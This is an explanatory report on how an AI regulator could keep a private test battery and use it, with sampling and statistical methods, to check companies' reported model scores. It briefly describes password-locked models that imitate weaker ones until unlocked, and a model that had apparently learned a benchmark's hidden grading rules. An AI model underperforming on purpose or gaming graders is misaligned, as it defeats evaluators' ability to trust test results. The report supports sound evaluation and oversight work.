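# Regulator-held private tests of AI models: learning from them and checking companies' results

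## What is a regulator's private test battery, and who proposed it?

A private test battery is a collection of tests for AI models whose questions and tasks the holder keeps secret from the companies that build the models. Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, proposed that a government regulator build up such a collection in *Certified Safe* (2024), his plan for licensing the most capable AI models in the United States. The regulator would use the tests to learn how models behave and to check what companies report about their own models.

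### How people test AI models

An evaluation, or test, gives a model tasks and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure a capability, such as finding a security hole in software. Others measure a tendency, such as how often the model relies on racial stereotypes. Still others measure the strength of a safeguard, such as whether the model still refuses a dangerous request after a user has repeatedly tried to trick it. A single question or task in a test is called an item.

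A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The most widely used benchmark when Salvador wrote was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2-XL, a model from before 2020, scored 32.4%. By 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90%, about the same as human experts in their own fields. Once every good model scores near the top, a benchmark can no longer show which is better, and Salvador notes that this happens to virtually all benchmarks within a few years.

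Many evaluations don't resemble an exam. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes several. In a "capture the flag" task, the model uses software tools to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get it to give harmful help. The institute also compares how well people do a task with the model's help versus with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

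A model's test score can be misleadingly high or low. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the model's training data, can raise it. For example, if a benchmark's questions and answers are on a public web page and a company includes that page in its training data, its next model can repeat answers that it could not have worked out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing programme in July 2026 partly to avoid this problem. The programme scores volunteers' models on "blind" data in a closed environment, so developers cannot train on the test data (NIST, 2026).

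Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, surrounding software and computing budget. Weak elicitation lowers the score. For example, a model may fail a programming task when it has to answer in one go, but pass when it can run its code, read the error message and try again. AISI admits it has a long way to go before it can claim to draw out the most a determined user might get from a model. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the tester tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

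A self-reported result is a score or finding that a company publishes, or submits to a government, about its own model, such as the table of benchmark scores in a launch announcement. Anyone who relies on such a table has to trust the company's choice of tests, its methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and its efforts to keep test material out of the training data, usually without seeing much of any of them.

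### The information gap

A company knows things about its model that its regulator does not, such as what went into the training data, which tests it ran but left out of the report, and how hard it tried on each test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether the conclusions carry over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

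Developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough also have an incentive to approve it, because they work for a firm that wants to release it. Salvador cites a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

Outright fraud is rarer, but it has happened in industries with much older regulators. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The scheme depended on the car recognising the test. An employee exposed it in August 2015 by telling regulators about the devices, against supervisors' instructions. Salvador takes the case as a warning for AI, where even the developers understand their products poorly and a regulator would find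 it harder to notice that something was wrong.

### The certification process in *Certified Safe*

Salvador proposes to fill the gap with approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for aircraft designs. Salvador borrows mostly from the FAA. His hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration (FAIA), would be part of the Department of Energy and oversee any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold no model had exceeded at the time.

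The company first reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the amount is above the threshold, the company must apply for permission to train. The application describes the model, its data and its security, and includes predictions of the model's benchmark scores at set points during training. If the actual scores fall outside the predicted range, the company must revise its forecasts, and in extreme cases the regulator can halt the training run.

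While the model trains, the regulator and the company write two documents. The regulator leads on one, the Certification Basis, which lists everything the company must demonstrate before it may release the model. The FAA's lists are exacting; one rule, for example, requires an airliner's emergency lights to have power for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador suggests what a list for AI might include but does not draft one. A model for wide public use might have to stay below a set rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. If it became clear during training that the model would be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might also require it to reliably obey the files that mark parts of a website as off limits to automated visitors.

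The company leads on the other document, the Project-Specific Certification Plan, which sets out the experiments, schedules and procedures that will produce evidence for every line of the Certification Basis.

After training, the company runs the planned experiments, with elicitation strong enough to bring out the model's worst-case behaviour, and hands over the data. Some requirements are too abstract for one test to settle, so the company must also argue step by step from the evidence that the model meets them. For instance, to show that a model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, a company might divide the work into stages and give test results for each.

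A board of FAIA officials and independent experts then checks the data and the arguments. It has full access to the model, and the FAIA can inspect the company's sites. If the evidence for a requirement is insufficient, the board can ask for more or conclude that the current model cannot meet the requirement. The company may then change the model, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use. If the evidence is sufficient for every requirement, the FAIA issues a document that specifies where and how the company may deploy the model, and it continues to inspect and test afterwards.

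### Where the private tests come in

Nearly all the evidence in this process comes from the company, which proposes the experiments, runs them and writes them up. Salvador suggests several checks on this evidence, three of which involve keeping something from the company.

One is secret replication. The FAA already repeats a sample of an applicant's experiments and sends up its own pilots to verify flight-test data. Salvador suggests that an AI regulator consider withholding the list of experiments it means to repeat. The company would know every experiment, since it wrote the plan, but not which results the regulator would check. Suppose a plan contains 100 experiments, the company has falsified the results of 5, and the regulator repeats 20 at random. The regulator has about a 68% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified experiments. If the company had seen the list, it could reduce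 that chance to zero by falsifying only results that were not on it.

Replication only repeats the company's own test. If the company chose an easy test, or trained the model on something very similar, repeating the test will produce the same inflated score. So Salvador also lets the regulator run new experiments during verification, drawn from what he calls its "accumulated private testing suite", which contains items the company has not seen. He says these experiments are meant to improve the regulator's understanding of the model.

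The remaining element is the growth of this suite over time. Each certification would leave the regulator with more tests and a better sense of what they reveal, so it would come to the next application less dependent on what the applicant chose to measure. Salvador uses the term "proprietary evaluations" and expects two benefits from them. They would be a pathway for regulatory learning, meaning the regulator's gain over time in knowledge of the technology, the firms and its own rules, which it can use to improve the rules. They would also give it "leverage for testing the reliability of firm experiments". If a company reported that its model gave harmful answers 2% of the time, and the regulator's own test on the same subject came out at 15%, the regulator would have good reason to ask how the company got its number. (It would not yet have proof of anything, because the two tests might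 differ in difficulty or in elicitation.)

Salvador lists this among his urgent recommendations, so he would have regulators start collecting tests before any approval regime exists. He also thinks the collection would partly make up for the government's difficulty in outbidding AI companies for talent, because no single company could match a regulator's private bank of experiments and knowledge of past models from many firms.

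All of this takes up only a few scattered sentences in a report of nearly sixty pages. Salvador does not explain how the tests would stay secret once the regulator had run them on a company's model, who would write them, what they would cost, or whether a company could contest a bad result on items it had never seen. He also doesn't say whether failing a private test could be enough on its own to reject an application. That last omission matters because the rest of the scheme relies on requirements that the company knows in advance. He wants the FAIA to publish guidance on how to show that a model meets the common ones, as the FAA does for its own requirements.

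The idea still gives his argument some support. He calls the danger of fraudulent experiments "blurry", meaning that nobody can yet judge how serious it is, and one reason he gives for hope is that a few false results may do little harm once the FAIA has private experiments of its own. Private tests would not help against another trick he describes, in which a company gives the regulator a different model from the one it deploys, or locks the model with a password so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. He treats that as a separate and deeper problem, and hopes that technical checks on the training hardware will help with it.

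### Regulators, testing institutes and outside evaluators

Salvador always has in mind a regulator, meaning a body with legal power to approve, forbid or recall a product, or to fine its maker. Most government bodies that test AI models today have no such power.

A testing institute can examine a model and report what it found, but it has no further authority. The best-known example is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In an account from before the name change, AISI judged the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe. It does aim to check companies' claims independently. Like a private tester, it wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it looks for ways to share enough with them to earn trust in its results without revealing its full methodology.

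The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Reports since October 2026 call it CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Companies work with it voluntarily. For cars, by contrast, a federal agency runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and uses what it learns to set binding standards, according to the same article.

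The US government's current secrecy about AI testing also differs from the kind Salvador proposes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The FAIA would hide test items, but the company would have its requirements in writing.

Outside evaluators are private organisations that examine a model under an agreement with its developer, often for a fee. Brundage and colleagues want a whole industry of them, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely only on government for expertise. They report that access to non-public information usually depends on one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. They also propose four levels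 of assurance for audits. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Salvador has another reason to want the tests in public hands. He objects to a scheme in which companies would buy regulation from private firms, because those firms would have no incentive to share what they learn and could close at any time, which would limit regulatory learning. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a testing institute, which can collect tests and compare models across companies for years. Early work by AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But a testing institute can't force a company to submit a model, and it can't block a model's release because of a bad result.

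Testing bodies without licensing powers, chiefly AISI, CAISI and its parent NIST, hold most of the private tests that governments now have. The United States has no regulator like the FAIA that could hold its own test battery.

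## Why can a secret test show what a published test cannot?

A company can report every number truthfully and still make its model look better than it is, through contamination, training aimed at a known test, or selective reporting. Keeping the test secret helps a great deal against contamination, somewhat less against aimed training, and hardly at all against selective reporting.

Contamination is often accidental. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the training data, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*.

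A developer who knows a benchmark can train a model for it without any leaked test items, by writing thousands of similar problems, tuning the model to the answer format, or working out what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data. Training of this kind does improve the model, but the improvement may not extend far beyond the test.

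In selective reporting, a company runs many tests and publishes only the ones that went well. *GardenBench* (2026) describes this as a result of how models are usually launched, with developers picking specialised benchmarks that show off the model's strengths. A company can also choose which version of the model to use for each test, or which rivals to compare it with.

If only the regulator has ever had the test items, they can't be in the training data, so secrecy removes contamination. It also makes aimed training harder, but a company can still guess that a regulator will test hacking and biology, and train for similar tasks. Secrecy doesn't prevent selective reporting. If a regulator ran 20 private tests and let the company choose 5 results to publish, the published results would mislead even if the items stayed secret. Preventing this requires deciding in advance which tests count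 and which version of the model takes them, and then reporting every result. In Salvador's scheme, the Certification Basis does part of this by listing, before anyone has seen the final results, what the company must demonstrate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends a voluntary version, in which developers publicly register a set of results that would indicate a substantial rise in risk.

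### Why a maker can beat any test it knows

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) cites reports that Fiat designed a diesel engine whose emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, and that the German emissions test lasted 20 minutes. The authorities had access to the cars and could have caught this by driving them for longer. But any test covers a finite number of driving conditions, and the maker knew which ones the test covered.

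They then prove a general version. Let a test be a finite set S of the inputs a system might receive, and let μ(S) be the share of real use that those inputs make up. There is always a model that gets every item in S right and everything else wrong, so its error rate in real use is 1 − μ(S). If the test items make up a millionth of real use, the model scores 100% on the test but fails 99.9999% of the time in real use.

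The proof constructs an M that gives the right answer on every input in S and a wrong answer on every other input. This requires at least two possible answers. The lemma also assumes infinitely many inputs, so that no finite test can cover them all, but the same construction works whenever X is larger than S. To build M on purpose, the maker has to know S.

This is a worst case. Nobody would sell M, because customers would notice at once. A more realistic example is a model that does ten points better on the test than on similar work elsewhere. The lemma shows that a score on a known test, by itself, puts no limit on how large that gap could be, and making the published test longer doesn't help. Keeping S from the maker is easier than examining how the company developed the model. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that such an examination would require the regulator to verify that the developer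 never tried a solution outside some limited class.

### What the regulator gains by hiding the items

Suppose the regulator draws n items at random from a very large pool, and the company has no chance to see them before the model is finished. Let p be the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. Each item is then like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the score is the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the score is likely to stray from p:

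P(|score − p| > e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

With e = 0.05, the formula bounds the probability that the score is off by more than five percentage points. With 200 items the bound is 2exp(−1), or 0.74, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. With 1,000 items it is 2exp(−5), or 0.013. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so the same confidence at 2.5 points requires 4,000. With 50 items, which is a large number if each is a long hacking task, the bound is above 1 and gives the regulator no guarantee.

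The bound is loose because it has to hold for every value of p. For a model that gets half the pool right, the actual chance that a 200-item score is off by more than five points is about 15%. A test of that size therefore gives some evidence, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a company of inflating its results by five points.

The coin-toss argument depends on the model and the test items being independent. With a published test they may not be, because the company could have had the items while it built the model. Buchsbaum and colleagues note that the usual statistics for test sets also depend on independence, which is why those statistics don't contradict the lemma.

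Selection weakens the guarantee even when the items are secret. If a company submits 27 versions of a model to a 1,000-item test and keeps the best score, the chance that at least one of the 27 scores is off by more than five points could be as high as 27 × 0.013, or about 36%. (Meta once privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard, as described below.)

The guarantee also covers only the kind of task in the pool. A thousand multiple-choice questions about viruses can measure precisely how well a model answers such questions, but not how well it would coach a novice through several weeks of laboratory work. In practice, test writers rarely choose items at random. Experts write a few hundred items that seem important to them, and no formula can determine whether those items represent the danger the regulator cares about.

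### Measured effects of contamination and aimed training

A direct way to measure how publication affects a test is to write a matching test, keep it private, and give both to the same models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a benchmark of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers. The researchers then checked that the two sets were alike. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from the old set and 4.4 from the new one, so the new problems were perhaps slightly easier.

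Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation partly caused the gaps. But the leading models of the time had little or no gap, and Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues are inclined to think that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and they think it unlikely that Mistral took special care with the training data for that model alone.

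School arithmetic tests soon became too easy to distinguish good models, but the problem returned with harder tests. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. The model must write code to fix each one, and automated checks test whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

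OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem text word for word. Engineers also audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected correct solutions or demanded features the problem never mentioned. Memorisation is especially helpful on faulty problems like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a parameter that the problem didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination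 had added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. The problem this time was faulty tasks rather than contamination, so keeping the tasks secret would not have fixed it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, uses the SWE-bench Verified case to argue that every leaderboard should come with audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

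The strongest recent evidence of contamination comes from Qin and colleagues, who studied four base models in November 2026. A base model has had only the first, general stage of training and continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. One model copied a programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong.

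| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash falls from first place to last after the adjustment. This is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. The adjustment can also miss leaks, because a model may have memorised items that it didn't write out.

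To look for aimed training, Qin and colleagues reran MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, a possibility Zhang and colleagues did much more to exclude.

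The researchers also found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had picked up the grading rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it wrote down all four ranges that the grading code checks. Unstated rules like these appeared in 14.3% of tasks during normal work, compared with 1.6% for the earlier Kimi-K3. The grading code is hidden from the model during the task, but the benchmark is hosted online, whereas a private test has to be hidden from the company as well.

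*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found a milder sign of memorisation in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed missing answer options better on public benchmarks than on newly generated items. CAISI has also compared models on public and private tests.

### Measured effects of selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Users can write new requests every day, so the test is hard to memorise in advance. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies still gained an advantage because the site let them test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

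To see how much a company could gain by choosing among several scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the difference was just noise, but a company could still keep the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

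Singh and colleagues also measured aimed training on the Arena. Users repeat themselves, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. A company with many past requests can therefore train for future ones. The researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests. With no Arena data, the model beat a fixed rival 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mix, it won 49.9% of the time. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to the Arena. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.)

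A company can also use different models for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team did this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". A regulator with its own private tests could prevent this by running them all on the same version of the model, ideally the one the company deploys.

Comparisons can mislead too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed large gains in reasoning from a training method called reinforcement learning. The replicators couldn't reproduce the gains because the papers had significantly understated how well the models did before that training.

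### Studies that found small gaps

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that companies tune their models to the reported benchmarks or choose strategically what to report. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading company had ever published a score on it, so the method could easily miss tuning or selective reporting by a single company.

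*GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from its benchmark's public and private items for 47 model configurations. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public items.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses existing data on 47 public models and 3,691 questions to compare models' answers to each question's original wording with their answers to a paraphrase. A model that had memorised a question should do better on the original. Xiao and Cheng first tried the method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. It detected most of those trained on the original questions and flagged neither of the two uncontaminated controls. Among the public models, the rankings from original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more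 than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed well-supported signs that contamination had favoured one model over the others.

Those models, which include the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, are old, and the ERNIE result shows that a newer model's rank can depend heavily on leaked items. The method also can't detect contamination that helps every model equally. This matters little to someone choosing the best model from a leaderboard, but a regulator usually needs to know how well each model actually performs. If every company's model scores ten points too high on a published safety test, the ranking is still correct, but all of them may pass a threshold that some should fail.

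Nearly all of this evidence also comes from tests on which companies want high scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a company that wants approval would prefer a low score. Contamination would then hurt the company, but weak elicitation would help it by lowering the score. Keeping the items secret does not prevent weak elicitation if the company runs the test.

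## How can a regulator check a company's results with its own tests?

A regulator that runs its own private test controls both the items and the elicitation. Its score will still rarely match the company's exactly, and many of the possible reasons are innocent. *Certified Safe* proposes comparing the two scores but doesn't explain how to tell an innocent mismatch from a suspicious one. Much of the method for doing so can come from existing guidance for outside testers and from ordinary statistics.

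### Before the private tests begin

Before it sees any results, the regulator should write down which tests it will run, how it will score them, how many attempts and how much computing power the model gets, and how large a gap between its results and the company's would prompt questions. Otherwise the regulator could be as selective as a company that publishes only its best scores. If it compares results on 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest company has a 64% chance of triggering at least one.

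Researchers call such a plan a preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers also draft their report and have it approved before they start work on the model. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

The regulator can also test its procedure on a case where it knows the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference the procedure finds is a false alarm.

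Next, the regulator has to establish which model it is testing. Different hosting firms may run the same model with different limits on input length, or store its weights (the numbers that training produced) at lower precision to save money, and this can change what the model can do. The International Network therefore advises testers to record the version, the host and all the settings. A regulator that holds the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and later compare it with the deployed copy's. If it has only online access, it can give both copies the same prompts and compare the answers. *Certified Safe* warns that this comparison may miss subtle changes, because a model's answers vary at random even when the model is unchanged.

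The regulator should then rerun one test for which the company has published a score. A contaminated public test is good enough, since the model has the same advantage in both runs. If the company reported 80% and the regulator gets 55%, something is probably wrong with the software, the prompts or the connection. The regulator should find the fault before it uses up any secret items.

Such faults are common enough to matter. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark, the official record contained blank answers from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. On another, the two runs used different examples despite following the same recipe.

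Published reports often don't contain enough detail for a rerun. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting. Developers' own reports had the largest gaps. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. So a difference that large between two honest testers is common, at least while they don't share their settings. A regulator could require the company to hand over its settings, which a testing institute can only request.

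### Replicating a secret sample

Once its set-up works, the regulator can repeat some of the company's own experiments. Suppose the company has submitted 40, of which 4 are unreliable, and the regulator picks 10 at random. There are C(40,10) ways to choose 10 experiments from 40, and C(36,10) of them contain only reliable ones. The chance of picking at least one unreliable experiment is

1 − C(36,10)/C(40,10) = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

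The 0.30 is the product of ten fractions, one for each experiment as it is picked. The first is reliable with probability 36/40, the second with probability 35/39 if the first was reliable, and so on.

The regulator would need to replicate 17 experiments to have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the four. If the company had falsified only the one result that mattered most, 10 replications would have a 25% chance of including it. The calculation assumes that replication always exposes a fault. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the four with 10 replications falls from 70% to 42%.

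If the company knows all 10 in advance, the chance of detection falls to zero, because it can keep the four unreliable results among the other 30. A company that knows only 5 can still reduce the chance to 48%. The safest course is to draw the sample after the company has submitted every result, because until then there is no list to leak.

Choosing experiments at random may waste effort on results that hardly matter. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, describes a more targeted practice in which assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. A company could guess many of those choices, so a regulator might combine the two methods. If it repeated 3 targeted experiments and 7 chosen at random from the remaining 37, it would still have a 59% chance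 of catching a company that had kept all four unreliable results away from the obvious targets.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often uncovers mistakes in the original testing, such as software errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The Forum also warns that full replication is expensive and may require techniques that a company considers trade secrets. These difficulties are real, although the Forum's members have an interest in emphasizing them.

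### Comparing public and private scores

To detect an easy or contaminated test, which replication would miss, the regulator needs private tests of the same ability, and it needs to know how precise their scores are. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test whose items are simply right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of items:

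standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 60% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 56% to 64%. (It is narrower than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality because it is an approximation that works well for large tests, not a guarantee.)

Elicitation can greatly reduce that precision. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and scoring the model on the rest. If a regulator did this with 500 private items, it might have only 125 left for scoring, and the standard error would double to 4.4 points. It could avoid this by tuning on public items that test the same ability.

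Related items also make a test less precise than it looks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive estimate, because a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. A private hacking test with ten tasks in each simulated network could have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small.

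Asking each question several times makes the score depend less on randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, asking four times instead of once halves the score's variance (the square of its standard error). In that example, the reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many times each question is asked, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions are on the test.

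Whether that remaining part matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. When the regulator replicates a published score, the questions are the same, so only the randomness in the answers matters. When it compares results on a public and a private test, it needs to know about accuracy on the wider set, so the margin of error has to be larger.

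A lower score on the private test doesn't show that the public score is inflated, because the private test may simply be harder. The regulator can allow for this by giving both tests to a second model. Here is an invented example with 500 items in each test:

| | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model | 80% | 61% |
| Reference model | 72% | 60% |
| Company's lead | 8 points | 1 point |

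The company's model dropped 19 points, but the reference model also dropped 12, so only the 7-point drop in the company's lead needs explaining.

To find out whether 7 points could be chance, the regulator first needs the standard error of each lead. Both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, then

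standard error of the lead = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

With r = 0.5, this gives 1.9 points on the public test and 2.2 on the private one. The two tests contain different items, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the change in the lead is √(1.9² + 2.2²), or 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 12.7 points and excludes zero. If the regulator had only the four total scores, it would have to leave out the correlation, the interval would run from −1.0 to 15.0, and the regulator could not rule out chance.

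So the regulator needs item-by-item results for both models, and the surest way to get them is to run both models itself. Copied scores are a common but poor substitute. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on openly released models and finds that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

A test of this size would also miss many real problems. Xiao and Cheng put the smallest effect that a study can detect 80% of the time at 2.8 standard errors, which is about 8 points in this example. If contamination had added 5 points, the regulator would detect it only about 40% of the time. A larger private test alone wouldn't fix this, because the 500 public items contribute too much error by themselves.

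Running many comparisons makes detection harder still. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, can apply Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. With 20, the most striking gap counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. Chance would produce the 7-point change about 1.6% of the time, so it would be significant if the regulator had planned only that comparison, but not if it were the most striking of 20.

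The comparison also depends on the reference model. If that model is contaminated too, the comparison understates the problem. If it is much weaker, a harder test may affect it differently. Xiao and Cheng tried to identify clean models by whether their training data ended before a benchmark came out, but this didn't isolate the effect of contamination. They found a stable effect only with a benchmark released midway through the models' training dates, so that clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

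Even careful matching of the two tests leaves some doubt, because they can still differ in difficulty after passing formal checks (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Writing the public and private items together might help. On *GIM*, which has public and private parts, the ability estimates from the two parts differed by about one standard error or less for 95% of the model configurations.

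### Finding the cause of a gap

If a gap is too large to be due to chance, the regulator should ask the company to explain it. The regulator can describe the ability it tested, the conditions and the size of the gap without revealing any test items. It should also ask for the prompts, software and amount of computing used for the published result, and for a record of every run and every model version tested. It can then check the company's explanation with follow-up tests.

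| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run new private items, with several attempts at each | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| Another model version | Run the published test on the regulator's copy and the company's copy | The copies score differently under identical conditions |
| Scoring faults | Have experts grade a sample of answers from both tests by hand | The gap disappears in the hand-graded scores |
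| Weaker elicitation | Run both tests with both sides' set-ups | The score changes with the set-up, whichever test the model takes |
| A different skill | Give both tests to other models and to people | Most of them show a similar gap |
| Contamination | Write new items that match the published ones but have new answers | The model drops further than clean models of similar ability |
| Selection | Rerun the published test and run the tests the company left out | The reruns or the unreported tests come out lower |

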